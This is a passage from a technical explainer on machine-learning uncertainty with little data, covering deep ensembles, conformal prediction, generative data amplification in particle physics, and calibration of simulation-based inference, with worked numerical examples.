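The deep ensemble captures most of the random-start part. It captures roughly 78% of the two parts combined for CIFAR-10, but only about 54% for the skin lesions. The skin-lesion training set was the smallest of the four, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to size.

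The study suggests that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more effectively than adding data, since averaging many networks cancels the effect of their random starts. But a larger ensemble does not reduce the uncertainty from resampling or correct errors that all its members share. More data can reduce the uncertainty from both resampling and random starts. In the ring experiment by Morales and colleagues, the models varied less with larger training sets, even though they probably differed only in their random starts.

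The bootstrap is also least justified when data are scarce. The proof that it gives the right answer applies only as n grows, and it assumes that the model family contains the true distribution. Reweighting 900 photographs of skin lesions cannot show what a model would have learned from a kind of lesion missing from all of them. Jiménez and colleagues compared bootstrap ensembles with networks trained on fresh datasets and found that the bootstrap still underestimated the variation.

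They also found that some Bayesian methods gave higher estimates with little data, but mainly because the methods had failed to learn the distribution. So an estimate can rise when data are removed even if it doesn't measure the right quantity.

### A narrow band around the wrong answer

With few examples, regularization can lead all the members of an ensemble to the same mistake, so the ensemble gives a narrow band around a wrong answer. The design of the network can also keep the members' predictions close together. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks for data made of connected points, such as molecules and road maps. In these networks, each point repeatedly combines its information with that of its neighbours, which smooths the predictions. The paper proves a limit on how much the members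 can disagree, which depends on how smooth the predictions are.

One task was to predict traffic speeds on roads without measurements. An ensemble of five networks had a typical error of 13.6, compared with 16.4 for a baseline that gave every road the same average speed and spread. But the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, even far from the roads it had trained on. As a result, the baseline described the speeds better overall, and the ensemble gave the true speeds only about a third as much probability density on a geometric average.

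Vieira and colleagues also trained on 5% of a collection of molecules, to imitate a shortage of data. Using five networks instead of one raised the likelihood of the correct values by only about 3%, compared with about 20% in well-known experiments on images. The calibration error became slightly larger.

Since disagreement cannot reveal a shared error, Jiménez and colleagues advise checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

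### Setting the width with held-out examples

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to decide how wide an interval should be. It works with any model, including a biased one:

1. Set aside n examples with known answers that the model has not trained on.
2. Give each a score for how badly the prediction misses the answer, such as the absolute error.
3. Sort the scores. If α is the acceptable share of misses, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
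4. For a new case, report every answer whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

With 100 examples and a target of 90%, the position is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. If the new case comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 101st among all the scores. The chance that it is one of the lowest 91 is therefore 91/101, or 90.1%. This calculation holds even if the model is wrong.

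In the earlier example, three models predicted means of 0, 1 and 2 when the truth was 5, so their average was wrong by 4. If an ensemble misses by about 4 every time, the held-out scores will be about 4, and the interval will be wide enough to include the truth. The interval will still be centred on the wrong value, because conformal prediction corrects the coverage but not the bias.

Ekmekci and Cetin tested this on a different task from the CT scans, using a diffusion model to restore handwritten digits from a noisy tenth of their pixels. Each true image's score was the negative log of its probability density, as estimated from the generated samples, so an image unlike all the samples had a high score. They randomly split 200 digits into 100 for calibration and 100 for testing, and repeated this 100 times for each of 100 target levels.

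The average coverage was almost exactly the target at every level. When the threshold came from 100 training images instead, the sets were larger than necessary and contained the true image more often than the target. Calibration therefore made a conservative method more precise in this case.

Averaging over 100 splits hides how much the result depends on which calibration set is used. With 100 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the standard deviation of coverage for future cases is about 3 percentage points across calibration sets, and about one set in 20 gives coverage below 85%. The standard deviation is about 6 points with 20 examples and about 1 point with 1,000.

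Very small calibration sets may not support a useful interval. With nine examples and a target of 95%, the threshold would be the tenth smallest score, but there are only nine scores, so only an interval containing every possible answer meets the guarantee. A narrower interval requires at least 19 examples for a 95% target and at least 99 for a 99% target. Setting examples aside for calibration also leaves fewer for training, which matters most when data are scarce.

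The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A different scanner or a different group of patients can violate this. The scan with metal implants is an extreme case, and a threshold calibrated on ordinary scans would carry no guarantee for it. The ensemble's epistemic map did highlight the implants, so the two methods are useful together.

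Even when the population stays the same, the guarantee applies only to average coverage across all patients. If 90% of patients have a common condition and their intervals contain the truth 95% of the time, the intervals for the other 10% can contain it only 45% of the time and overall coverage will still be 90%. Calibrating each group separately would fix this, but the rarer group may have too few examples.

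Conformal prediction also needs a correct answer for each held-out case. A CT scan has one in its reference image, but a randomly generated face does not. To calibrate an error bar on the share of old faces that a generator produces, a developer would need a whole training set with a known true share for each calibration example, so a developer with only one training set can't calibrate the error bar this way.

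## Can generated samples carry more information than the training set?

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), physicists test theories by comparing recorded collisions with simulated ones, so they need at least roughly as many simulated collisions as real ones. Simulation is slow because it follows every particle through the detector. *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (Watts and Crow, 2024) reports that one of the LHC's experiments spent half its computing power on this simulation during one multi-year run. A planned upgrade will increase the data about tenfold.

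A generator trained on simulated collisions can produce new ones orders of magnitude faster than the simulator can. This saves time only if the training set is much smaller than the number of collisions needed. But all the generated collisions come from one learned distribution and share its errors, so it is unclear how many simulated collisions a million generated ones can replace.

### Where the error stops falling

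In *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2021), Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar illustrate the problem with an idealized generator. They drew 100 points from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, fitted a normal distribution to them, and drew new points from the fit. They then estimated the true mean by averaging the new points.

The average of the 100 training points typically misses the true mean by 0.1, and the fit inherits this error. Averaging m generated points adds a separate error of about 1/√m. Because the two errors are independent, their variances add up:

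typical error = √(1/100 + 1/m).

| Points averaged | Error with points from the true distribution | Error with points from the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.183 | 0.208 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.115 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.105 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.100 |

Matchev and colleagues confirmed in 100,000 simulated experiments that adding the variances predicts the total error. Even unlimited samples from the fitted model give no better estimate of the mean than the 100 training points.

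### Why a fit can still beat its data

The average of the training points is already the best estimate of the mean, so the fit could not improve on it, but a fit can improve estimates of other quantities. In *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026) consider the share of the same normal distribution that lies between 0 and 0.5, which is 0.191. They use 1,000 training points and fit only the mean.

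Counting the training points in this range estimates the share with a standard error of √(0.191 × 0.809/1,000), or 0.0124. The fitted mean has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or 0.032. But an error in the mean only shifts the curve, and the probability entering the range at one end mostly replaces what leaves at the other. The fitted share changes by 0.047 times the shift, so its standard error is 0.0015. Matching this by counting would take about 70,000 points from the true distribution.

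Physicists call this gain "amplification". A model's equivalent sample size is the number of independent points from the true distribution that would give an estimate as accurate as one from unlimited model samples. Dividing it by the training set size gives the amplification factor G, which here is 70. G depends on the quantity being estimated. It is 1 for the mean and would be about 1.6 for the share of points above 0. The gain comes from knowing that the distribution is normal, information that simple counting doesn't use.

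For a whole histogram, we can estimate the gain from the number of parameters. Suppose b bins each have a true share of 1/b. If we estimate the shares by counting n training points, their squared errors add up to (b − 1)/(bn) on average. If we instead fit a correct model with k parameters, the sum is at most about k/(bn) when n is large. G is therefore at least about (b − 1)/k, which grows with the number of bins. Narrower bins make the counts noisier, but we still fit only k parameters.

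Neural networks are not given the right formula in advance. *GANplifying Event Samples* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a GAN could still produce a gain. The lecture notes *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) describe the simplest case, with 100 training points on a line and 20 bins of equal probability. A curve fitted to those points was worth about 500 points. The first 100 GAN samples were worth about 100 real points, but the next 900 added only about 100 more, so all 1,000 were worth about 200 real points.

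*Calomplification* (2022) made a similar comparison for calorimeters, the parts of a detector that measure energy. A generator trained on 1,000 simulated particle showers produced a million more. The generated showers were only about as accurate as the training set for means and other broad features, but for fine details they were as accurate as a simulated set more than 50 times the size of the training set.

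### The objection from information theory

Matchev and colleagues argue that these gains disappear if physicists already make the best possible use of the training set. Suppose that they simulate collisions with a top quark mass of 173 GeV (a unit of mass and energy), and that the resulting training set happens to fit 175 GeV equally well. A generator trained on this set has no way to tell which mass is right, and its samples will have the same ambiguity however many there are. In terms of mutual information I, with θ as the mass,

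I(θ; generated samples) ≤ I(θ; training set).

Their theorem assumes that the generator replaces the entire simulation and that analysts can use any method. The proof is that training a generator and using its samples is itself one way to analyze the training set, so the best analysis that includes this step cannot be better than the best analysis overall.

This is consistent with the experiments, which compared generated samples with raw counts. Raw counts do not exploit the smoothness of the distribution, so they do not make the best use of the data. Matchev and colleagues accept that a generator can help a poor analysis. In their deliberately silly example, an analyst randomly discards half of the simulated collisions. A generator trained on all of them would make up for the loss, giving a G of 2.

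Diefenbacher and colleagues agree that using the same knowledge twice gives no extra benefit. If we know that some data follow a parabola, fitting a parabola to samples from a generator trained on ten points should be no better than fitting one to the ten points directly. They still defend generators on practical grounds, because nobody has a perfect method for analysing collisions.

The theorem also does not rule out an information gain from generators that replace only one stage of the simulation. Suppose that physicists have simulated a million collisions but ran the slow detector stage on only 100,000 of them. A generator trained on those 100,000 can simulate that stage for the other 900,000, which contain information that would otherwise be hard to use.

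A more practical objection is that a gain of unknown size is of little use, because physicists have to report the uncertainty of their results. Matchev and colleagues therefore require physicists to predict the error bars of a generated histogram without knowing the true distribution, and to show that these error bars are not too small but are still smaller than those of the training set.

### Two theoretical limits

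Watts and Crow derive a limit on how many samples to generate from the width of histogram bins. For N points, they make the width proportional to N^(−1/M), where M should be between 2 and 3. If M is below 2, the bins are so narrow that noise dominates, and if it is above 3, they are so wide that they blur the distribution's shape. They assume that a generator learns details down to the width for M = 2. If it produces GN samples and the width stays the same, then

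(GN)^(1/M) = N^(1/2).

Here G is the number of generated samples per training point, regardless of how useful those samples are. Since M can be at most 3, GN can be at most N^(3/2), so G can be at most √N. (The paper's abstract has the inequality backwards.) With 1,000 training points, the limit is about 32,000 generated samples.

To test the limit, Watts and Crow copied each of 2,000 training points many times and moved every copy to a random position within its bin. For a normal distribution, the copies stayed close to the truth up to a G of about 45, which is √2,000, and then got worse. But because no copy leaves its bin, each bin has the same share of points as in the training set, so the copies estimate these shares no more accurately than the training set does. Watts and Crow note that the errors in the bin counts are √G times as large as they would be for independent points, or 6.7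 times at a G of 45.

The limit therefore does not apply to the equivalent sample size. In the example by Bahl and colleagues, the fit had an equivalent sample size 70 times its 1,000 training points, well above the factor of √1,000, or about 32. Diefenbacher and colleagues say the limit applies when the generator has no built-in assumptions about the distribution, but the fit assumes a normal distribution.

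Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2019) set a much stricter test in *Sample Amplification*. A method receives n examples and returns a larger dataset. A verifier who knows the true distribution, but has not seen the n examples, tries to tell this dataset from one of only independent draws. If the distribution has k possible outcomes, the method can add on the order of n/√k examples without the verifier reliably noticing. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 outcomes, that is ten more, up to a constant factor. For a normal distribution in d dimensions with an unknown mean, the limit is on the order of n/√d. Axelrod and colleagues prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

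A method can pass this test with far fewer examples than it needs to learn the distribution. For k outcomes, learning the distribution takes on the order of k examples, but generating one extra example takes only about √k. The method passes by mixing a few new examples with many real ones. If the verifier also sees the original examples, mixing no longer works, and passing the test becomes as hard as learning the distribution. Axelrod and colleagues, like Matchev and colleagues, state that amplification adds no information, but suggest that it could make existing information easier for some algorithms to use.

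The fitted normal distribution shows how much these standards differ. If we fit its mean to 100 points and generate 10,000 samples, the samples estimate the share between 0 and 0.5 as accurately as about 4,100 true points would, but they estimate the mean only as accurately as 99 would. Watts and Crow would allow only 1,000 samples. The 10,000 samples would also fail the test by Axelrod and colleagues, because their average is typically off by 0.1, while the average of 10,000 true points would be off by only 0.01.

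### A ring with a sharp inner edge

Bieringer, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem of error bars in *Calibrating Bayesian Generative Machine Learning for Bayesiamplification*. They used points in a plane that form a ring, with no points within a radius of 4. The density rises steeply just outside this radius, then falls slowly at larger radii. They drew five independent training sets of 10,000 points each.

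Their generator was a continuous normalizing flow, which gradually moves points from random noise to the ring. It had only 2,498 weights. To estimate its epistemic uncertainty, they compared two ways of finding other weights that fit the training set.

Particle physicists usually use the variational method, and often call the result a Bayesian neural network. The method replaces each weight with a Gaussian and learns the Gaussian's mean and width during training. The training loss penalizes moving away from the prior, and a factor k sets the strength of this penalty. A larger k makes the learned distribution smoother and its estimated uncertainty larger. The method treats the errors of different weights as independent.

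The alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from an ordinary trained network and changes its weights in small random steps. It accepts or rejects each step according to how well the new weights fit the data, and saves the weights at regular intervals. The step size affects how much the saved networks differ.

A generated point has no correct answer to compare it with, so Bieringer and colleagues measured coverage for histogram bins:

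1. They divided the plane into bins that each contain the same share of the true distribution.
2. They drew up to 50 sets of weights for each training set and generated a large sample with each, keeping the weights fixed throughout the sample.
3. They counted the points in every bin. For an 80% interval, they took the range that holds the middle 80% of the counts from the different sets of weights.
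4. They checked whether this interval contained the true value, and repeated the check for all five training sets.
5. With five training sets, the coverage of one bin can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, so they averaged it over all the bins.

They tried four settings for each method and kept the one with the best coverage. Both methods were conservative with few bins and looked well calibrated on average with many bins.

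The average was misleading for the variational method because its intervals were overconfident at radii between 4 and 5 and slightly conservative further out, and the two errors cancelled. The variational flow had smoothed the sharp edge, putting too few points below a radius of 4.5 and too many between 4.5 and 5. All five flows had this error, and their intervals were too narrow to account for it.

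The Monte Carlo method smoothed the distribution only very close to the edge, and its intervals were well calibrated or slightly conservative at all radii. The two methods estimated similar amounts of uncertainty, but the variational method was more biased because it depended more strongly on the prior. Reducing k narrowed the smoothed region but made the ring's tail too heavy.

Bieringer and colleagues found the problem by averaging over all angles but keeping the radii separate. This was easy because they knew where the sharp edge was. In data with many dimensions, the right direction to examine may be hard to guess.

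### How many real points is a bin worth?

With calibrated uncertainties, we can calculate an equivalent sample size for each bin. If a bin contains t independent points on average, the count has a standard deviation of about √t, so its relative error is 1/√t. For the generator, let ḡ be the average count over the different sets of weights and σ its standard deviation, so that the relative error is σ/ḡ. Setting the two relative errors equal gives

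t = ḡ²/σ².

If the average count is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 20, the relative error is 2%, and the bin is equivalent to 2,500 independent points. The generated sample has to be large enough for the standard deviation to reflect differences between the weights rather than sampling noise.

With the relative error, conservative uncertainties lower the estimated gain, which is the safer mistake. Choosing the t whose variance equals σ² would instead give t = σ², so a larger uncertainty would make the generator seem more valuable.

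Adding up t over all the bins and dividing by the training set size gives the amplification factor. When there were many bins, the factor for the Monte Carlo flows was about 0.012 times the number of bins. The generated data therefore became more accurate than the training set at around 100 bins, and the estimated factor was more than 100 for the finest histograms.

The gain grows in proportion to the number of bins because t settles at a constant value. With 10,000 training points, a slope of 0.012 means that the flow estimates each bin as precisely as a count of about 120 points would, with a relative error of 9%. If we split a narrow bin in two, the flow's density is still uncertain by about 9% in each half, so each half is also equivalent to about 120 points. But the training points are divided between the halves, and with 40,000 bins there is an average of one training point for every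 four bins.

By the earlier formula for a correct model, a slope of 0.012 corresponds to a fit with about 80 parameters, far fewer than the flow's 2,498 weights. The flow's smoothness apparently limits the shapes it can learn.

A gain of 100 makes 10,000 points as useful as a million only for some purposes. Neighbouring bins share the same errors, so combining bins does not average the errors out, whereas combining independent points would. Generated samples therefore do not improve estimates of the mean.

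Bieringer and colleagues knew the true distribution, so they could check the estimated gain. With more than about 1,000 bins, the Monte Carlo flows were as accurate as a true sample of the estimated size. With fewer bins, they were more accurate than estimated because the uncertainties were conservative. With many bins, the variational flows were less accurate than their estimated sample size implied because of the smoothed edge.

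This work shows that the three requirements set by Matchev and colleagues can be met on a simple problem, but Bieringer and colleagues used the true distribution to choose the best settings. They suggest that physicists could calibrate the uncertainties on a separate region of the data and apply them elsewhere. However, a region without sharp edges would not have revealed the smoothing.

### Estimating the gain without a large test set

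Bahl and colleagues developed two ways to estimate the gain when no large test set exists. Their averaging method uses an ensemble or a Bayesian network to estimate the share of events in a chosen region. If I is the average share and σ² is its variance between networks, after subtracting sampling noise, the equivalent sample size is

n_equiv = I(1 − I)/σ².

Suppose the networks put 5% of events in a region on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The equivalent sample size is 0.05 × 0.95/0.001² = 47,500. With 10,000 training events, G would be 47,500/10,000 = 4.75. For small regions, this calculation is nearly the same as the formula by Bieringer and colleagues.

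On a four-dimensional ring, excluding the innermost and outermost regions, the method estimated a G of 2.8 when the true value was 1.3. The method correctly predicted the failure in the outermost region, where G was close to zero.

They also tested collisions that produce a pair of top quarks, using ensembles of ten networks and about 500,000 training events. They looked at a high-mass range that contains only 0.08% of the events, or about 400 training events. A standard network had a G below 1. Two other networks had the symmetries of special relativity built in, and G was close to 1 for one and above 1 for the other. For a rarer type of collision with four additional jets, the estimated G was about 10 for both of these networks, but the test set was too small to check this estimate.

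The averaging method cannot detect errors within a region, so Bahl and colleagues also devised a differential method. They train a classifier to distinguish generated events from training events, which reduces each event to a single score. They then measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores. For two samples from the same distribution, with sizes n and n_train, the average gap is proportional to

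√(1/n + 1/n_train).

The equivalent sample size is the n at which this formula gives the gap that remains when the generated sample is very large. The method measures large gains poorly, because increasing n from ten times n_train to infinity reduces the gap by only 5%.

The differential method is also a much stricter test. When Bahl and colleagues compared samples from a two-dimensional ring with a large test set, G was 3.8 for the radius alone but only 0.04 for the classifier's score, which also responds to errors in the angle. For the top-quark collisions as a whole, every network had a G far below 1, but in the high-mass range, where the training set had few events, the best network reached 1.7. The generated events therefore described the collisions worse than the training set did overall, but the best network's events described that range better.

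Both methods can overestimate the gain. The averaging method relies on disagreement between networks, so a bias they all share makes n_equiv too large. Bahl and colleagues warn that estimates may also be too optimistic when the training set is too small for reliable uncertainties. They suggest checking how much the result depends on the prior.

A persistent bias also limits the equivalent sample size, whatever the size of the training set. In the earlier example of a model that always adds 0.01 to a bin's true probability of 0.1, the equivalent sample size cannot exceed 0.1 × 0.9/0.01², or 900. With 100 training examples, a gain is possible, but with 10,000 the generated samples are equivalent to less than a tenth of the training set. Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that a network too simple for the distribution has such a limit, which only a change of architecture can raise. They also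 say that nobody has yet separated this limit from the effect of having too little data.

Matchev and colleagues ask why generators, if they could enlarge simulated datasets, shouldn't also be used to enlarge the experiment's own recordings. Diefenbacher and colleagues answer that amplification is safe only when the distribution is as smooth as the network assumes and has no important features too small for the training set to reveal. Physicists can be fairly sure of this for a simulation they designed. But recorded collisions may contain something unknown, such as a small bump caused by a new particle. A generator that had smoothed the bump away would produce millions of collisions without it.

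## Can a posterior learned from few simulations be trusted?

Scientists also use simulators to infer the quantities that produced an observation. For instance, an epidemic simulator takes an infection rate and a recovery rate and produces a map of who is ill. Health officials have the map and want the rates. Running the simulator is simple, but calculating the probability of a particular map would mean adding up the probabilities of every course the epidemic could have taken to reach it.

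Simulation-based inference trains a neural network to avoid this sum:

1. Draw values for the simulator's parameters θ, here the two rates, from a prior p(θ) that describes how plausible each value was beforehand.
2. Run the simulator with these values to get a simulated observation x.
3. Repeat until there are n pairs of parameters and observations.
4. Train a network on the pairs to output a distribution of θ for any x.
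5. Give the network the real observation.

The network's output approximates the posterior p(θ | x), where θ stands for the simulator's parameters and x for the observation. This section uses w for the network's weights. In the most direct version, neural posterior estimation, the network is usually a normalizing flow that gives a different distribution over θ for each observation.

The training set size n is the number of simulations, and some simulators need hundreds of processor hours per run. According to the practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), most successful applications have needed at least a few thousand simulations. In 106 published applications, the number of simulations had no significant correlation with the number of parameters, so there is no simple rule for choosing n.

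In cosmology, *How many simulations do we need for simulation-based inference in cosmology?* (2025) extrapolated from smaller training sets that a network would need about 4,000 simulations to extract all the information in the power spectrum, a standard measure of how matter clumps at different scales. A larger set of new simulations confirmed this. *Benchmarking Exact, GP-Emulated, and Simulation-Based Inference for Late-Time Cosmology* (2026) compared two combinations of astronomical data. The posterior was stable from 30,000 simulations for the less informative combination, but stabilized only at 50,000 for the other. More informative data give a narrower posterior, so fewer simulations probably fall close enough to it to determine its shape.

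### Testing against known answers

The true posterior is unknown for most simulators, but new observations can be simulated from known parameters. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) use such observations to measure expected coverage in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*. They repeatedly draw parameters from the prior, simulate an observation, and find the smallest region that contains, say, 95% of the learned posterior's probability. The expected coverage is the share of repetitions in which this region contains the parameters that produced the observation.

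A network that ignores the observation and always returns the prior passes this test, because parameters drawn from the prior fall in its 95% region 95% of the time. A second measure is therefore necessary, such as the average log density that the learned posterior assigns to the true parameters.

Suppose the prior is uniform between −3 and 3, and the correct posterior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table compares four learned posteriors, excluding observations near the ends of the range.

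| Learned posterior | Coverage of 95% regions | Average log density |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | −0.21 |
| Twice as wide | 99.99% | −0.53 |
| A third as wide | 49% | −3.12 |
| Same as the prior | 95% | −1.79 |

The narrow posterior is worse than the prior by both measures, so a scientist would have been better off running no simulations. Hermans and colleagues also argue that overconfidence harms science more than underconfidence does. Wrongly excluding the true value can send research in the wrong direction, while a posterior that is too wide only fails to exclude some false values.

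Each of the common methods tested was overconfident on at least one of seven problems, which ranged from queues to colliding black holes. The training sets contained 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Small sets tended to make the overconfidence worse, but large ones did not always prevent it.

Sequential methods did especially badly with few simulations, although they are meant to save simulations. They learn a rough posterior first, then run further simulations only where that posterior is high. If the first posterior wrongly excludes some values, later rounds may never simulate them and so cannot correct the mistake. Testing these methods also takes many simulations because each run of the method is valid for only one observation. Hermans and colleagues repeated the procedure for 300 observations, so testing a method that uses 1,000 simulations per run took 300,000.

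Ensembles of five networks, trained on the same simulations from different random starts, had higher coverage than single networks, though some ensembles were still overconfident. Averaging posteriors that disagree produces a wider posterior. For instance, if two posteriors each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their centres are 0.6 apart, their average has a standard deviation of 0.32. Training each network on its own resample of the simulations did not always help, perhaps because each network then saw fewer distinct simulations.

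A posterior learned from few simulations is not always overconfident. *Simulation-based inference has its own Dodelson-Schneider effect* (Homer, Friedrich and Gruen, 2024) used a cosmological problem with Gaussian noise and observations that depend linearly on the parameters, so the correct posterior could be calculated. The learned posteriors had acceptable coverage at every training set size tested. With few simulations, their centres varied more between repetitions, but the posteriors were wide enough to allow for this.

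The extra width was considerable. The traditional method for such problems estimates the covariance matrix of the noise from n simulations. If the observation has d numbers and the simulator has k parameters, allowing for errors in that matrix multiplies the posterior variance by roughly

1 + (d − k)/(n − d).

With 100 numbers and three parameters, the variance grows by a factor of about 1.5 for 300 simulations and about 1.1 for 1,000. Homer and colleagues found that simulation-based inference inflated the variance by at least as much. Their problem was much simpler than most in the earlier comparison, which may explain the better coverage.

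### Balancing a classifier

Another way to learn a posterior is neural ratio estimation, which trains a classifier on pairs of parameters θ and observations x. The classifier learns to distinguish matched pairs, in which x was simulated from θ, from shuffled pairs, in which the two are independent. If d(θ, x) is the probability the classifier gives to "matched", then d/(1 − d) estimates how many times more plausible θ is after observing x. Multiplying this ratio by the prior gives an estimate of the posterior.

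Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, add a condition to the training:

(average d over matched pairs) + (average d over shuffled pairs) = 1.

A classifier that meets this condition is called balanced. The training loss includes an added term equal to λ, usually 100, times the squared difference between this sum and 1.

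Suppose θ is A or B with equal probability, and the observation points to the true value 80% of the time. The correct posterior then gives 80% probability to the value the observation points to. The table shows how the penalty changes if the classifier implies a different posterior.

| Posterior probability of the indicated value | Sum of the two averages | Penalty with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the prior) | 1.000 | 0 |
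| 60% | 1.020 | 0.04 |
| 80% (correct) | 1.000 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.915 | 0.72 |

The prior and the correct posterior are both balanced. The penalty is small for anything between them and large for an overconfident posterior.

For the general case, Delaunoy and colleagues start from the fact that if a classifier d̂ is balanced, the product

[p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x)] d̂(θ, x)

adds up to 1 over all pairs, so it is itself a probability distribution. The KL divergence from the distribution of matched pairs to this one equals the average of log(d/d̂) over matched pairs, where d is the best possible classifier. Since a KL divergence is never negative, d̂ tends to be no larger than d on matched pairs. A similar argument shows that a balanced classifier also tends to be less sure than the best one that shuffled pairs are shuffled. Both effects move the posterior towards the prior. The best classifier is itself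 balanced, so with enough simulations the condition does not prevent the network from finding the correct answer.

These results hold only on average over observations. A balanced classifier can be overconfident for some observations if it is underconfident enough for others. The penalty also has to be estimated from small batches of pairs, so a trained classifier is only approximately balanced.

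In experiments with 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, the balanced method was conservative on every problem, while the ordinary one was often overconfident when simulations were few. Balancing made the posteriors less informative with small training sets, but this loss disappeared as the training sets grew. On a particle physics problem with 1,024 simulations, a penalty strength λ of about 25 was enough to remove the overconfidence, but above about 1,000 the posterior began to collapse to the prior. Delaunoy and colleagues recommend starting with a small λ and raising it until the posterior is conservative, which requires enough spare simulations to measure coverage.

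The thesis *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) extends balancing to normalizing flows. Balanced flows were conservative on most problems, but every method was overconfident, with or without balancing, on a problem whose posterior consists of two crescents. The thesis also notes that most applied papers that report overconfidence do nothing to correct it.

### A prior that is calibrated before training

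Balancing relies on a penalty during training, which can be a problem with very few simulations. Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead average over many sets of weights that fit the simulations D:

p̂(θ | x) = ∫ p(θ | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Ten simulations hardly restrict the weights, so the average depends mostly on the prior over the weights, p(w). This prior is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same standard deviation for every weight. It is convenient but can imply something quite wrong about the simulator's parameters.

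Suppose again that the simulator's parameter is uniform between −3 and 3. If the prior keeps all the weights close to zero, a normalizing flow hardly changes its starting noise, so it outputs roughly a standard normal distribution for every observation. Its 95% region runs from −1.96 to 1.96 and contains the true parameter only 1.96/3, or 65%, of the time, so the model is overconfident before it has seen any data. A prior with a larger standard deviation changes the average output, but there is no reason for that to be calibrated either. On an artificial test problem, none of the standard deviations that Delaunoy and colleagues tried gave a calibrated model before training.

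The solution starts from the parameter prior p(θ), the only answer that is calibrated without any simulations. A weight prior that allowed only this answer would be calibrated, but the network could not learn. The aim is therefore a weight prior that allows a range of answers whose average is p(θ).

They describe this range with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Each function f takes a pair (θ, x) and returns a posterior density. For any finite set of pairs, the function's values follow a joint normal distribution. A function μ gives the mean, which they set to the prior, μ(θ, x) = p(θ). A kernel K gives the variances and correlations, and makes similar pairs have similar densities.

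The proof that this is calibrated is short. Before training, the averaged posterior at any pair is the expected value of f at that pair. For a Gaussian process, this is

E[f(θ, x)] = μ(θ, x) = p(θ).

The averaged posterior is therefore the parameter prior, which has exactly the right expected coverage at every level, whatever the kernel. In the example, the prior p(θ) is 1/6 between −3 and 3. Individual functions can be above or below this value at any point, but their average equals it.

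A Gaussian process can produce functions that are negative in places or do not integrate to 1, so the method still needs a neural network, which always outputs a valid density. Delaunoy and colleagues keep normal distributions for the weights but give each weight its own mean and standard deviation. They adjust these until networks with weights drawn from the distributions produce outputs that resemble draws from the Gaussian process. This needs no simulations if the ranges of the parameters and observations are known. The match is imperfect, but on the test problem the adjusted prior was almost perfectly calibrated.

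The proof applies only before training. No theorem shows that the posterior stays calibrated after the network has learned from ten simulations, so its calibration has to be tested.

### From ten simulations to a few hundred

Delaunoy and colleagues trained with the variational method, which Bieringer and colleagues also used in their ring experiment, and averaged the posteriors from 100 sets of weights. They report conservative posteriors on four test problems with as few as about ten simulations, but ordinary neural posterior estimation produced narrow posteriors that could exclude most of the plausible values.

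Delaunoy is more cautious about these experiments in the thesis, writing that coverage was sometimes slightly too low and that nothing strictly guarantees a conservative result. The method may also need orders of magnitude more simulations than ordinary networks to be equally informative.

Weakening the influence of the weight prior can reduce this drawback. A factor called the temperature multiplies the penalty for moving away from the prior. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 made the posteriors informative with fewer simulations but sometimes overconfident. Researchers therefore have to choose between a cautious answer and an informative one, and they need test simulations to do so.

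On the problem with the adjusted prior, epistemic uncertainty started low, rose, and then fell as n grew. Before training, nearly all the networks give slight variations of the parameter prior, so they agree. This resembles the epistemic uncertainty hole in image classifiers, but agreement does less harm here because the distribution the networks agree on is wide and calibrated. A user who looked only at how much the networks disagree would still be misled.

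The cosmology test used simulations of how matter clumps under gravity. The full collection of 44,100 simulations took more than 35 million processor hours to produce, or about 800 hours each. Delaunoy and colleagues used 2,000 of them, 1,800 for training and 200 for testing, to infer the density of matter in the universe and how strongly it clumps. They summarized each simulated universe in 24 numbers describing how often galaxies occur at various distances from one another.

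A single ordinary network was overconfident when trained on few simulations. The Bayesian network was conservative and assigned a higher average log density to the true parameters. A few hundred simulations were enough to make its posteriors both calibrated and informative. However, the Bayesian network's results are for a temperature of 0.01, because it did not learn well enough at a temperature of 1. On the other problems, the posteriors at 0.01 were sometimes overconfident.

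With 200 test simulations, a measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a true coverage of 93%. The comparison was also with a single network, and an ensemble might have been less overconfident. The power spectrum contains much the same information as the 24 numbers, so the estimate of 4,000 simulations for it suggests that a few hundred simulations can give a reliable posterior but not the narrowest one the data allow.

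The results also depend on choices that the proof doesn't specify. The kernel determines which posteriors are treated as plausible before training, and a poor choice could slow learning or steer it toward wrong posteriors. The variational method only approximates the posterior over the weights. Averaging 100 networks also requires about 100 times as much computation per prediction, although this hardly matters when one simulation takes 800 hours.

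### Borrowing a prior from other data

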